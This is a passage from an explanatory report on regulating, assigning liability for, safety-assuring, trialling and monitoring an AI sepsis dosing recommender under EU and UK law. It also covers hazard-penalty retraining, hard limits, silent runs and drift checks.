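A sepsis recommender would be high-risk under Article 6 of the AI Act, which puts AI in that category if it is itself a medical device and an independent body must assess it before sale. Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, requires that assessment for software that informs treatment decisions. If those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm, the software belongs in class III, the strictest class. A sepsis recommender probably belongs in class III because a wrong vasopressor dose can kill. Makers of class III devices must normally study them in patients,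 though the study need not be a randomised trial.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output
- interpret the output correctly
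- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt it safely

The doctor treating the 71-year-old can already override the dose, so the right to refuse adds little. The duty to explain the system's limits is more useful. A provider could tell the doctor that the system was never tested in a trial, averages four hours of data and has no field for a leg raise. But the provider can't explain why doctors in the training records gave some patients more fluid than others, because nobody recorded their reasons. Article 14 requires providers to share what they know about a system, which leaves out much of the uncertainty about a sepsis dose.

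Under Article 26, the hospital must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must suspend use and alert the provider and the authorities.

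The word "support" could matter a good deal. A doctor who gets 60 recommendations a day can't re-examine the patient for each one, so a hospital that assigns her to oversee them all has arguably not supported her. But the Act doesn't say how many recommendations one person can oversee, and a hospital could easily conclude that it has complied once it has given her a training course and put her name on a form.

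The EU AI Act does less for patients than for their doctors. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when certain high-risk systems help make decisions about them, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some of those decisions. Both apply only to uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage, so neither covers a dosing system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. National consent rules may still require doctors to tell patients about such a system.

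A single assessment covers both the AI Act and medical-device law. The independent body that examines the device also checks whether it meets the AI Act's requirements, and the maker can keep one set of technical documents. Makers report injuries to patients through the medical-device reporting system, so they don't have to report the same injury twice.

These AI duties don't apply to medical devices yet. An amending law, the AI Omnibus (Regulation 2026/1744), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the high-risk rules, according to the National Law Review. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The second date applies to a sepsis recommender and is a year later than the original deadline in a table from FEDIL, a Luxembourg business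 federation. Medical-device law still applies in full during the delay, so a company can't sell an unassessed recommender.

### The United Kingdom's safety standards and planned reforms

Britain still regulates medical software under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. England also has two clinical-safety standards for health software, which have legal force under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. In their 2018 versions, DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that installs the software.

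Both standards require a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training. The manufacturer and the hospital must each keep a log of hazards, decide how to control them, and produce a safety case. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The hospital can't simply adopt the manufacturer's documents, because some hazards are local. For example, if the hospital's records omit fluid that ambulance crews gave, the software may treat a patient who has already had two litres as having had none.

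The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) plans much wider reform. In September 2025 it set up a national commission on AI in healthcare, whose call for evidence received 761 responses. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that the existing framework was sufficient. Respondents chose to reply, so the figure doesn't measure opinion in general.

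The commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes a proposal for staged authorisation, in which a hospital would first use a new model under close supervision and the regulator would authorise wider use once the model had performed well. The commission also wants continuous monitoring, public access to safety information, and stronger enforcement powers for the regulator. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* includes other recommendations, that contracts should clearly divide responsibilities between manufacturers and healthcare providers, and that providers should train their staff.

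The government published its response on 6 October. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) reports that the regulator accepted all 44 recommendations and chose ten priorities for the next year, including stronger accountability. The response did not immediately change the law, so a hospital installing a sepsis recommender in December 2026 would still have to follow the 2002 regulations and the two safety standards.

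### If the doctor follows harmful advice

Regulation is meant to prevent harm, but a family that wants compensation has to rely on liability law. In England that usually means a negligence claim. The family must show that the doctor owed the patient a duty of care, that the treatment fell below the required standard, and that this caused the harm.

Suppose the doctor follows the system's recommendation and the woman dies of kidney failure two days later. An expert for the family believes another half litre of fluid would have saved her.

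The court would apply the Bolam test, from a 1957 case, to decide whether a responsible body of professionals would have acted the same way. Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don't* applies this test to doctors who use AI. Bolitho, a 1997 case, added that the professionals' opinion must have a logical basis. The guidelines allow a restrictive approach to fluid, and the patient has a history of heart failure, so many intensive-care doctors would probably defend the dose. The family's best evidence is that the patient's heart pumped more strongly when the doctor raised her legs. The doctor had planned to give fluid until she read the screen. If the software was her only reason for changing her mind, she would find the decision harder to defend, even if the dose itself was within normal practice.

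The family must also prove causation, which may be harder. In an invented example, 40 of 100 patients like her die without the extra fluid and 30 die with it. If the fluid harms nobody, it would have saved 10 of the 40 who died, or 25%. English courts generally ask whether proper treatment would more likely than not have prevented the harm, and a 25% chance does not meet that test. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords refused to compensate a patient merely for the reduced chance of recovery that a doctor's negligence had caused. A court would also look at the individual patient, and the leg raise might persuade it that the fluid had a better than average chance of saving her. But nobody has reliable figures for most sepsis decisions.

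If the doctor was negligent, the hospital that employs her usually has to pay. This is called vicarious liability, and it applies even if the hospital itself did nothing wrong. The family could also sue the hospital for its own failures, such as installing the system without training staff or leaving one doctor to check 60 recommendations a day. That claim could succeed even if the doctor was not negligent, but the family would need more evidence about how the hospital was run.

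The company that made the system is harder to sue, for reasons given by Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but software supplied without hardware doesn't appear to count as a product. Even if it did, the family would have to find and prove a defect in an opaque system. The company could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The family could sue the company for negligence instead, but would still have to show what the developers did wrong. Mistimed doses in the training data would be good evidence of a mistake, if the family's experts could access the data.

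### If the doctor rejects sound advice

Now suppose the doctor ignores the recommendation and gives the half litre. The patient's lungs fill with fluid, she needs a ventilator, and she dies. This time the family's expert thinks the system was right.

The same Bolam test applies, and the doctor has a good defence. She examined the patient, whose heart responded to a leg raise, and followed an approach that the guidelines allow. Rejecting the advice isn't negligent in itself. Kennedys' *Are we moving towards a duty on clinicians to adopt artificial intelligence* noted in 2025 that British doctors have no duty to use AI when treating patients, let alone to follow its advice.

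She would be in a weaker position if she had dismissed the recommendation without looking at the patient. The hospital's log would record the system's warning against more fluid, and a lawyer would ask why she ignored it. A warning from any source can be a reason to check, even if it might be wrong. The hospital would again be liable for her negligence, and possibly for its own if it had installed a system that gave so many useless recommendations that doctors stopped reading them. The company would normally owe the family nothing, because its system gave correct advice that nobody followed.

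For now, a doctor's safest legal course is to stay within accepted practice, whatever the software recommends. This protects patients from strange advice, but it also discourages doctors from following recommendations that are better than accepted practice, and the main reason to build such a system is to provide those. If a randomised trial showed that patients did better when doctors followed the system, professional opinion would change, and doctors would eventually need a reason to reject its advice.

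Bolam and Bolitho predate this kind of software. English courts have not settled how far a doctor may defer to AI or how hard she must question it, so any account of how they would apply the two cases is a prediction.

### Are clinicians becoming "liability sinks"?

Lawton and colleagues argue that clinicians may absorb legal blame for AI recommendations they can't properly understand or control, much as a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine. They compare the doctor to a driver using Tesla's Autopilot, which in many collisions switched itself off less than a second before impact. The driver could not have regained control in that time, but would probably still be liable in a country like the UK, where liability for road accidents depends on fault.

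Their argument is based on how claims work in practice. NHS guidance requires a health professional to take the final decision and warns that she may be legally accountable for it. Her negligence is easier to prove than a defect in the software, and suing her also involves her employer, which can afford to pay. A clinician who loses can ask the software company to contribute to the damages under a 1978 Act, but she must first show that the company is liable to the patient, and its contract may rule out such claims. *Accidental injustice* (Fotheringham and Smith, 2024) similarly concludes that courts would probably hold clinicians solely negligent for harm caused by software defects.

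NHS doctors don't usually pay damages themselves, but Lawton and colleagues point out that when the employer pays, it does so because a court has found the doctor at fault. Clinicians involved in serious incidents can also suffer depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress, and some have killed themselves. Normally they can at least learn from a mistake, but if nobody can explain the system's advice, they may learn only to stop using it.

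A more serious objection is that, under the Bolam test, the doctor wasn't negligent, and so isn't liable, if the recommended dose was within normal practice and she could not have detected the error. The patient's family may then get nothing, because the claim against the company is so difficult. Errors of this kind are the hardest to detect in sepsis, and the family is more likely than the doctor to bear the loss from them.

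The argument is more convincing for errors that a doctor could have caught with more time. Suppose the software misses two litres of fluid recorded on the paper chart, a doctor with ten patients doesn't notice, and the patient dies. A court might well decide that a reasonable doctor would have checked the chart. The hospital's workload and the company's faulty data feed contributed at least as much to the death, but the claim against the doctor is the easiest to prove.

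American law can shift liability towards clinicians in another way. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, blocks most claims under state law that a device was unsafe. The Court had decided in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that 510(k) clearance generally doesn't block them. A recommender with premarket approval could therefore leave an injured patient able to sue only the doctor and the hospital.

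Lawton and colleagues would prefer software that doesn't recommend a treatment. It might instead predict what would happen under each option, and the clinician and patient would discuss the predictions and decide together. They accept that the clinician might still be liable, but think she would be more comfortable with a decision she understood. This works well for their example of starting insulin for diabetes, but less well in septic shock, where the patient may be sedated and the clinician has only minutes to decide. A prediction of how the patient would respond to more fluid would also depend on the same past records as a recommended dose, and those records leave out some of the reasons for treatment decisions.

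Another option is to treat the AI as a member of the clinical team, so that the law could attribute its mistakes to the hospital or the company. A court would then have to choose what standard to hold the AI to. A company might object that the standard of a reasonable clinician was too high, but it would then be admitting that its system gives worse advice than a doctor, and few hospitals would want to buy the system.

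Insurance might be simpler. Fotheringham and Smith want law reformers to consider risk pooling, in which clinicians and software companies pay into a shared scheme that compensates patients. A family could then get money without proving whether the doctor or the software was mainly to blame. But a company with a dangerous product might rely on everyone else's payments, so the scheme would have to charge companies with worse safety records more. It would also need a way to recognise harm from a bad dose, which is difficult because many sepsis patients die even with good treatment.

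### The EU's new rules on defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) removes some of the obstacles to suing a software company. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product whether or not it comes with hardware. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

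The directive also makes both easier to prove. If a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its training and test data. The court must presume a defect if the company fails to comply, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. From August 2028 those rules should include Article 14 of the AI Act, so poor design for human oversight could help a family win compensation.

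The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. This would help claimants when the software is an opaque neural network, but not in every sepsis case. The woman's family would still have to show that a defect in the software probably contributed to her death, and the company would reply that four in ten patients like her die anyway.

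The directive excludes free and open-source software unless someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity. The AI Clinician's developers published their code, so a university that only made it available would probably fall outside the rules, but a company that built a commercial product from it would be covered. A hospital that substantially modified a company's system, perhaps by retraining it on its own patients' data, could become liable as a manufacturer.

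In September 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people who sue on the basis of fault by letting courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal made little difference for systems that recommend treatment. According to its introductory text, the proposal didn't need to cover harm that follows from a human decision when the AI has only given advice, because the harm can be traced to the human. A family in the EU that blames a doctor for accepting a recommended dose therefore still has to rely on national law, which generally requires proof that the doctor was at fault.

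## What can safety engineering, trials and monitoring add?

A family can sue only after a patient has been harmed, while safety engineers try to find the danger beforehand. Their main tool is the safety case, in which a company identifies the relevant risks and argues that it has dealt with each one well enough. A company that works from a checklist instead shows that it followed certain technical standards, and everyone assumes the product is safe. English standards already require safety cases from manufacturers and hospitals. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* reports that the nuclear industry was the first to use them, and that British railways, petrochemical plants and the military adopted them later.

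### Building the argument

For the AI Clinician, the main claim might be that the system is acceptably safe for adults with septic shock in two named intensive care units, provided a doctor approves every dose. That claim would need support from several smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The software never recommends a dose outside agreed limits | Tests of the recommendation for each of the 750 states |
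| The software receives a full record of the patient's fluid and drugs | Comparison with the paper charts |
| Doctors stop most of the dangerous doses that remain | Simulations, then records from the ward |
| Patients do at least as well as under usual care | A randomised trial |

A reviewer can see at once which claims lack evidence. Habli and colleagues value safety cases partly because writing one exposes unstated assumptions. In this example, a hospital could check the first two claims within months, the simulated-ward experiment gives some support for the third, and nobody has evidence for the last.

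Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for building such an argument around a machine-learning component. It has six stages:

1. Decide what the component must do to keep the whole system safe, including what people will do if it fails.
2. Turn those needs into requirements that engineers can test.
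3. Check that the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify the model against the requirements.
6. Install it in the wider system and test it there.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for software that brakes a car when it detects a pedestrian. According to the paper, the full process produces 34 pieces of evidence. If a check fails, the engineers go back to an earlier stage.

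AMLAS fits a sepsis recommender less well. Hawkins and colleagues wrote it mainly for supervised learning, in which each training example comes with a correct answer. People can label whether a photograph contains a pedestrian, but a patient's record doesn't show what dose would have been correct. Experts or regulators must also set the acceptable level of risk before AMLAS is applied, and in sepsis, experts disagree about that too.

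In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to reinforcement learning. They argue that engineers should judge whole sequences of actions, because it is hard to say whether a single action is safe on its own. They demonstrated their version on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a destination without hitting an obstacle or spending more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. A simulated vehicle can crash as often as testing requires, but nobody has a simulator of septic patients that is good enough for the same purpose.

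### Four dangerous decisions

In 2022, Festor and colleagues applied parts of AMLAS to the AI Clinician. The team included several of the system's developers and two safety specialists from the University of York. Because the researchers couldn't define the right dose, they used expert opinion and published research to define four decisions that looked clearly wrong. They then counted how often clinicians had made these decisions in the Boston records.

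| Scenario | Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mm Hg | No vasopressor, and no more than 20 mL of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| B | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| C | Mean arterial pressure of 55 or below and central venous pressure of 5 or below | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
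| D | Mean arterial pressure of 75 or above, central venous pressure of 15 or above, and more than 10 litres of fluid retained | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

Central venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart. Festor and colleagues call it a poor guide to how much fluid is in a patient's body, but the records contained no better measure.

The team then retrained the system with a changed reward, subtracting 30 points whenever a clinician in the training records had made one of the four hazardous decisions. Clinicians had made such a decision at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points (about 2.2%). The original AI Clinician would have made one at 20,079 points and the retrained version at 18,929 (1.9%), 12% fewer than the clinicians.

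### Does the result hold up?

The clinicians' four counts in the table add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the stated total, possibly because some decisions fall under two scenarios. Festor and colleagues describe C as a subset of A, but that accounts for at most 356 of the 1,000. The other 644 would have to fall under both B and D, meaning that a patient with high blood pressure and too much fluid received the top dose of both treatments. This is possible, but more than a fifth of all B decisions would have to be like this, even though patients in the condition described in D account for only 1% of the data.

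An addition error seems more likely, given the round number. If the clinicians' true total was 22,489 and the other totals are correct, the retrained system made hazardous choices about 16% less often than they did, so the error made the improvement look smaller than it was.

A more serious problem is that the reported totals come from the training data. Festor and colleagues chose the 30-point penalty by trial and error, settling on one large enough to change the policy, and then counted hazardous choices in the same records. The method needs a test on new patients, because a system that learns to avoid mistakes in its training records can still make them elsewhere.

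The thresholds are also open to dispute, since doctors have no agreed definition of low or high blood pressure. The researchers sensibly repeated the comparison over a range of thresholds. The AI Clinician made significantly fewer hazardous choices in A, B and D, but not in C. However, the researchers' statistical test treats every decision as independent. A patient whose pressure stays low all night contributes many similar decisions, so the p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is.

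Some of the clinicians' "hazardous" decisions were probably deliberate. Clinicians were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients with less organ failure and lower lactate, who may have been coping well. A patient with bleeding around the brain may need unusually high blood pressure. Festor and colleagues also acknowledge that some dying patients remained in the data despite efforts to exclude them. Withholding a vasopressor from a dying patient may be good care, but the analysis counts it as an error and the retrained system learns to avoid it. Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues warn that when records treat all sepsis as reversible, they bias models towards more aggressive treatment (*Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?*, 2026).

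Most of the hazardous decisions come from scenario A, so a system can lower its total by recommending vasopressors more often. The AI Clinician already did this, possibly because of mistimed doses in its training data, and the retrained version recommends low doses even more often. The system's early critics worried about low vasopressor doses for patients with normal blood pressure. None of the four scenarios covers this, so the safety score could improve while that fault got worse.

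The scenarios would not flag the recommendation for the 71-year-old woman with pneumonia either. Her pressure of 57 is just above the limit in scenario A, and the system recommends a vasopressor anyway. Festor and colleagues say a fully developed system should cover more hazards, such as giving extra fluid to patients with heart failure. But a rule against this would support the system's advice to give her no more fluid, even though her leg raise suggests she might benefit from some.

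### Penalties and hard limits

If 1.9% of the retrained system's recommendations are hazardous, a doctor who gets 60 recommendations a day would see about one hazardous one daily. Some remain because a penalty makes the algorithm less likely to choose a treatment but does not rule it out.

The AI Clinician's original scale adds 100 points for survival and subtracts 100 for death. If we ignore the discount for later rewards, each extra percentage point of survival adds 2 points, so a 30-point penalty for a hazardous dose cancels out a gain of 15 percentage points. Suppose the system estimates that such a dose would raise a patient's chance of survival from 60% to 80%. The dose gains 40 points and loses 30, so the system still recommends it. An estimate based on ten past patients could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points.

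With a hard limit, the software removes a prohibited dose from the list of options before the algorithm chooses, so the algorithm cannot select it, however large the estimated benefit. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, argues that developers should not represent firm clinical prohibitions only as large negative rewards, because an optimiser can still choose a prohibited action if its estimated benefit outweighs the penalty.

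Imrie and colleagues describe an intermediate method, in which engineers score violations separately and cap their expected total. Because the cap applies to the average, individual violations can still occur, and Zhao notes that it may not be enough for rare but severe ones.

Hard limits suit scenario B well. A developer can easily block the top vasopressor dose for anyone whose pressure is above 95, and a doctor can still order it for a patient with a brain injury. Hard limits suit scenario A less well, where the danger is a lack of treatment. A rule requiring some treatment doesn't determine whether the patient needs fluid or a vasopressor.

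A limit on sudden changes in vasopressor dose would also help. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), which describes the public benchmark that Gross later used, warns that these changes can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. The AI Clinician could recommend such changes, and none of the four scenarios covers them. Software could compare each recommended dose with the current one and block any large increase or decrease.

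Experts have to choose where to set a hard limit, and the system will follow a badly chosen limit as rigidly as a good one. Limits are therefore most useful for extreme doses, where experts mostly agree, although doctors already catch most errors at those doses.

### Keeping the safety case up to date

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recommends that engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. Habli and colleagues argued in 2020 that most safety cases are static in practice. A team finishes the argument before launch, and it describes a hospital that may soon change. Habli and colleagues proposed a dynamic safety case, which engineers keep revising with evidence from use because they can't settle every safety question during design.

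One reason is that the system being assured includes the clinician. Suppose the safety case assumes that doctors stop 83% of dangerous doses, as they did in the simulated ward. After a year of mostly sensible advice, the hospital repeats the simulation and finds that they now stop only 60%. If the software produces 10 dangerous doses in every 1,000 recommendations, doctors would now fail to stop about four instead of about two. The software hasn't changed, but the safety case no longer holds, and the hospital would have to retrain staff, tighten the dose limits or stop using the software.

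Habli and colleagues also want people to agree before launch on how much loss of control and how much uncertainty are acceptable, but they don't propose a figure. Without one, a hospital could keep updating its safety case and never reach a result bad enough to make it stop using the system.

### Six rungs of evidence

Zhao reviewed reinforcement learning across healthcare and arranged the evidence a system needs into six rungs:

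1. **Formulation:** whether the states, treatments and rewards make clinical sense.
2. **Identification:** whether past records can support a fair comparison between treatments.
3. **Estimation:** how well the policy would probably perform, according to several methods and with the uncertainty stated.
4. **Stress testing:** whether the result survives different rewards, patient groups and assumptions.
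5. **Prospective evaluation:** whether the system helps when people use it in real care.
6. **Lifecycle monitoring:** whether it goes on helping after launch.

The ladder comes from a single-author narrative review and has no pass marks. It is still useful for comparing sepsis systems, though the two detection tools below fit it only loosely because they don't choose treatments.

| System | Furthest evidence | Main weakness |
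|---|---|---|
| AI Clinician | Rung 5 begun, with a registered silent study | Unrecorded reasons for past treatment and a possible timing fault (rung 2) |
| OVISS | Rung 4, on past records | The mortality result depended on how researchers set up the model |
| Tan and colleagues' note-based policy | Rung 3, with a check in Amsterdam | No way to rank policies trained on different rewards |
| Pei and colleagues' language-model policy | Rung 3, with a partial check in Beijing | Very few past patients whose treatment matched the policy |
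| TREWS (detection) | Rung 5, and in routine use | No randomised comparison |
| Epic Sepsis Model (detection) | In routine use | Independent testing came after wide adoption |

The AI Clinician's silent study, XP1, had the limited aim of confirming that the software runs reliably in four working intensive care units, according to its protocol on ClinicalTrials.gov. The investigators planned the bedside study, XP2, as preparation for a large randomised trial, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva.

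A randomised trial could make up for some weaknesses in earlier evidence, such as confounded training records. But researchers need that evidence to decide whether a trial is safe and worthwhile to start.

### How large would a trial have to be?

Suppose 30% of patients die under usual care and a recommender would reduce this to 27%. A trial would need about 7,100 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Two recent trials comparing vasopressors with fluids enrolled 1,563 and 1,000 patients.

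That calculation assumes doctors follow the advice closely enough for patients to get the full benefit. If doctors follow only some of it and patients get half the benefit, the trial would need about 29,000 patients. The trial would also measure the combined effect of the software and the doctors who use it, so its result might not apply to a hospital with more junior staff or heavier workloads.

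Researchers would have to decide whether to randomise patients or hospitals. If one doctor treats some patients with the system and others without it, she may start applying its advice to everyone, which would hide its effect. Randomising whole hospitals avoids this but requires even more patients.

These costs help explain why so few systems reach this stage. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems* reports that few medical AI models have moved beyond work on past records, and that even fewer have shown a meaningful benefit in randomised trials.

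### A warning from sepsis detection

Hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone independent had tested it. Epic, which sells electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. The model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis but does not recommend treatment.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. They measured the area under the curve, which is how often the model gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's documents gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.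 At the alert level the hospital used, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites scores from elsewhere that range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The model probably performed poorly partly because it used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis, so the model was partly detecting their suspicion.

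Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and did better than the first version at every site. But when the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The alert threshold needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

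The study also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site, because those patients met the criteria within an hour of evaluation and had no blood count yet. It measured accuracy and did not test whether the alerts saved lives. In August 2025, Epic said 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one.

Researchers could discover the first version's failure because they could find out which patients had sepsis. A dose recommender could fail just as badly without being discovered by the same kind of study.

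### Running the system silently

In silent running, the software processes live patient data but clinicians don't see the output. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent run of the second version of Epic's model at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals. The model calculated a score every 15 minutes during 198,494 encounters, before the hospital group had decided whether to use it.

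The hospitals learned, without risk to patients, that the model would have caught 82% of sepsis cases at one possible alert level, but staff would have had to assess about nine flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model was also less accurate in intensive care than in the emergency department.

Running a dose recommender silently, with its advice hidden from doctors, can catch missing data, impossible doses and sudden jumps. Staff could also count how often the system makes one of Festor and colleagues' hazardous choices, and how often it disagrees with doctors. A silent run can't show which is right when they disagree, or how doctors will react once they see the advice.

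### Giving no recommendation

A system could abstain from recommending a dose when it has too little evidence. For example, the hospital could require at least 30 similar past patients who received the recommended treatment. That rule would block a recommendation based on ten patients, even if nine of them survived.

Developers can also train several models and compare their recommendations. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) tested a rule that gives a vasopressor only if a set share of the models recommend it. When too few do, the rule withholds the vasopressor, which is itself a treatment decision. It would be safer to show no recommendation and tell the doctor why.

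Abstention catches unusual patients and rarely used treatments, but it misses confounding, because models trained on the same misleading records can all recommend the same wrong dose with high confidence. It may also leave doctors without advice in complicated cases, where they most want help.

### Recording overrides

When a doctor rejects a recommendation, the software can prompt her to pick a reason from a short list, such as missing data, an examination finding or disagreement with the plan. If twelve doctors in a week report that the system has left out fluid given by ambulance crews, the hospital has probably found a fault in its data feed. A log of these answers would also give future developers the reasons that the old records lack.

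The log won't contain bad advice that doctors accepted. It also won't show when a doctor moved her dose towards a recommendation she thought she had rejected, unless the software sometimes asks for her dose before showing its recommendation. And a tired doctor may click the top reason on the list every time, or choose the one that would be easiest to defend in court.

Clinicians can also be wrong to override a recommendation, so hospitals should review a sample of accepted recommendations as well as rejected ones. They should not treat a low override rate as proof that the system works.

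### Watching for drift

Drift is a change in patients, equipment or practice that makes a system less reliable. Dutta and colleagues checked for it by recalculating their model's accuracy every week, and found none over almost six months. A hospital can't calculate a treatment recommender's accuracy this way, but it can track the system's inputs and recommended doses. If a laboratory changes its equipment and the system then goes from recommending a vasopressor for 30% of patients to 45%, someone should investigate.

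A system that gave bad advice from the first day and never changed would show no drift. Death rates vary too much to reveal a modest problem quickly. In a unit that treats 300 septic patients a year, of whom 30% usually die, chance could easily produce a rate from 25% to 35%. A recommender that raised the true rate to 33% could go unnoticed for years.

### Deciding who can switch it off

Zhao recommends that developers state in advance what will trigger a review or a return to the earlier system, and who has the authority to intervene. In a hospital, that person should be reachable at night and should not need the manufacturer's permission to act. Reasonable triggers would include a recommendation above a hard limit, a failed data feed, or a cluster of overrides for the same reason.

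A named person with clear authority to switch the system off can prevent a long delay once staff have noticed a problem, but can't act on a fault that nobody has seen. The hospital also has to make it practical to work without the system. If doctors rely on it for their first estimate of every dose, switching it off at night is also risky, so they need regular practice at choosing doses unaided.
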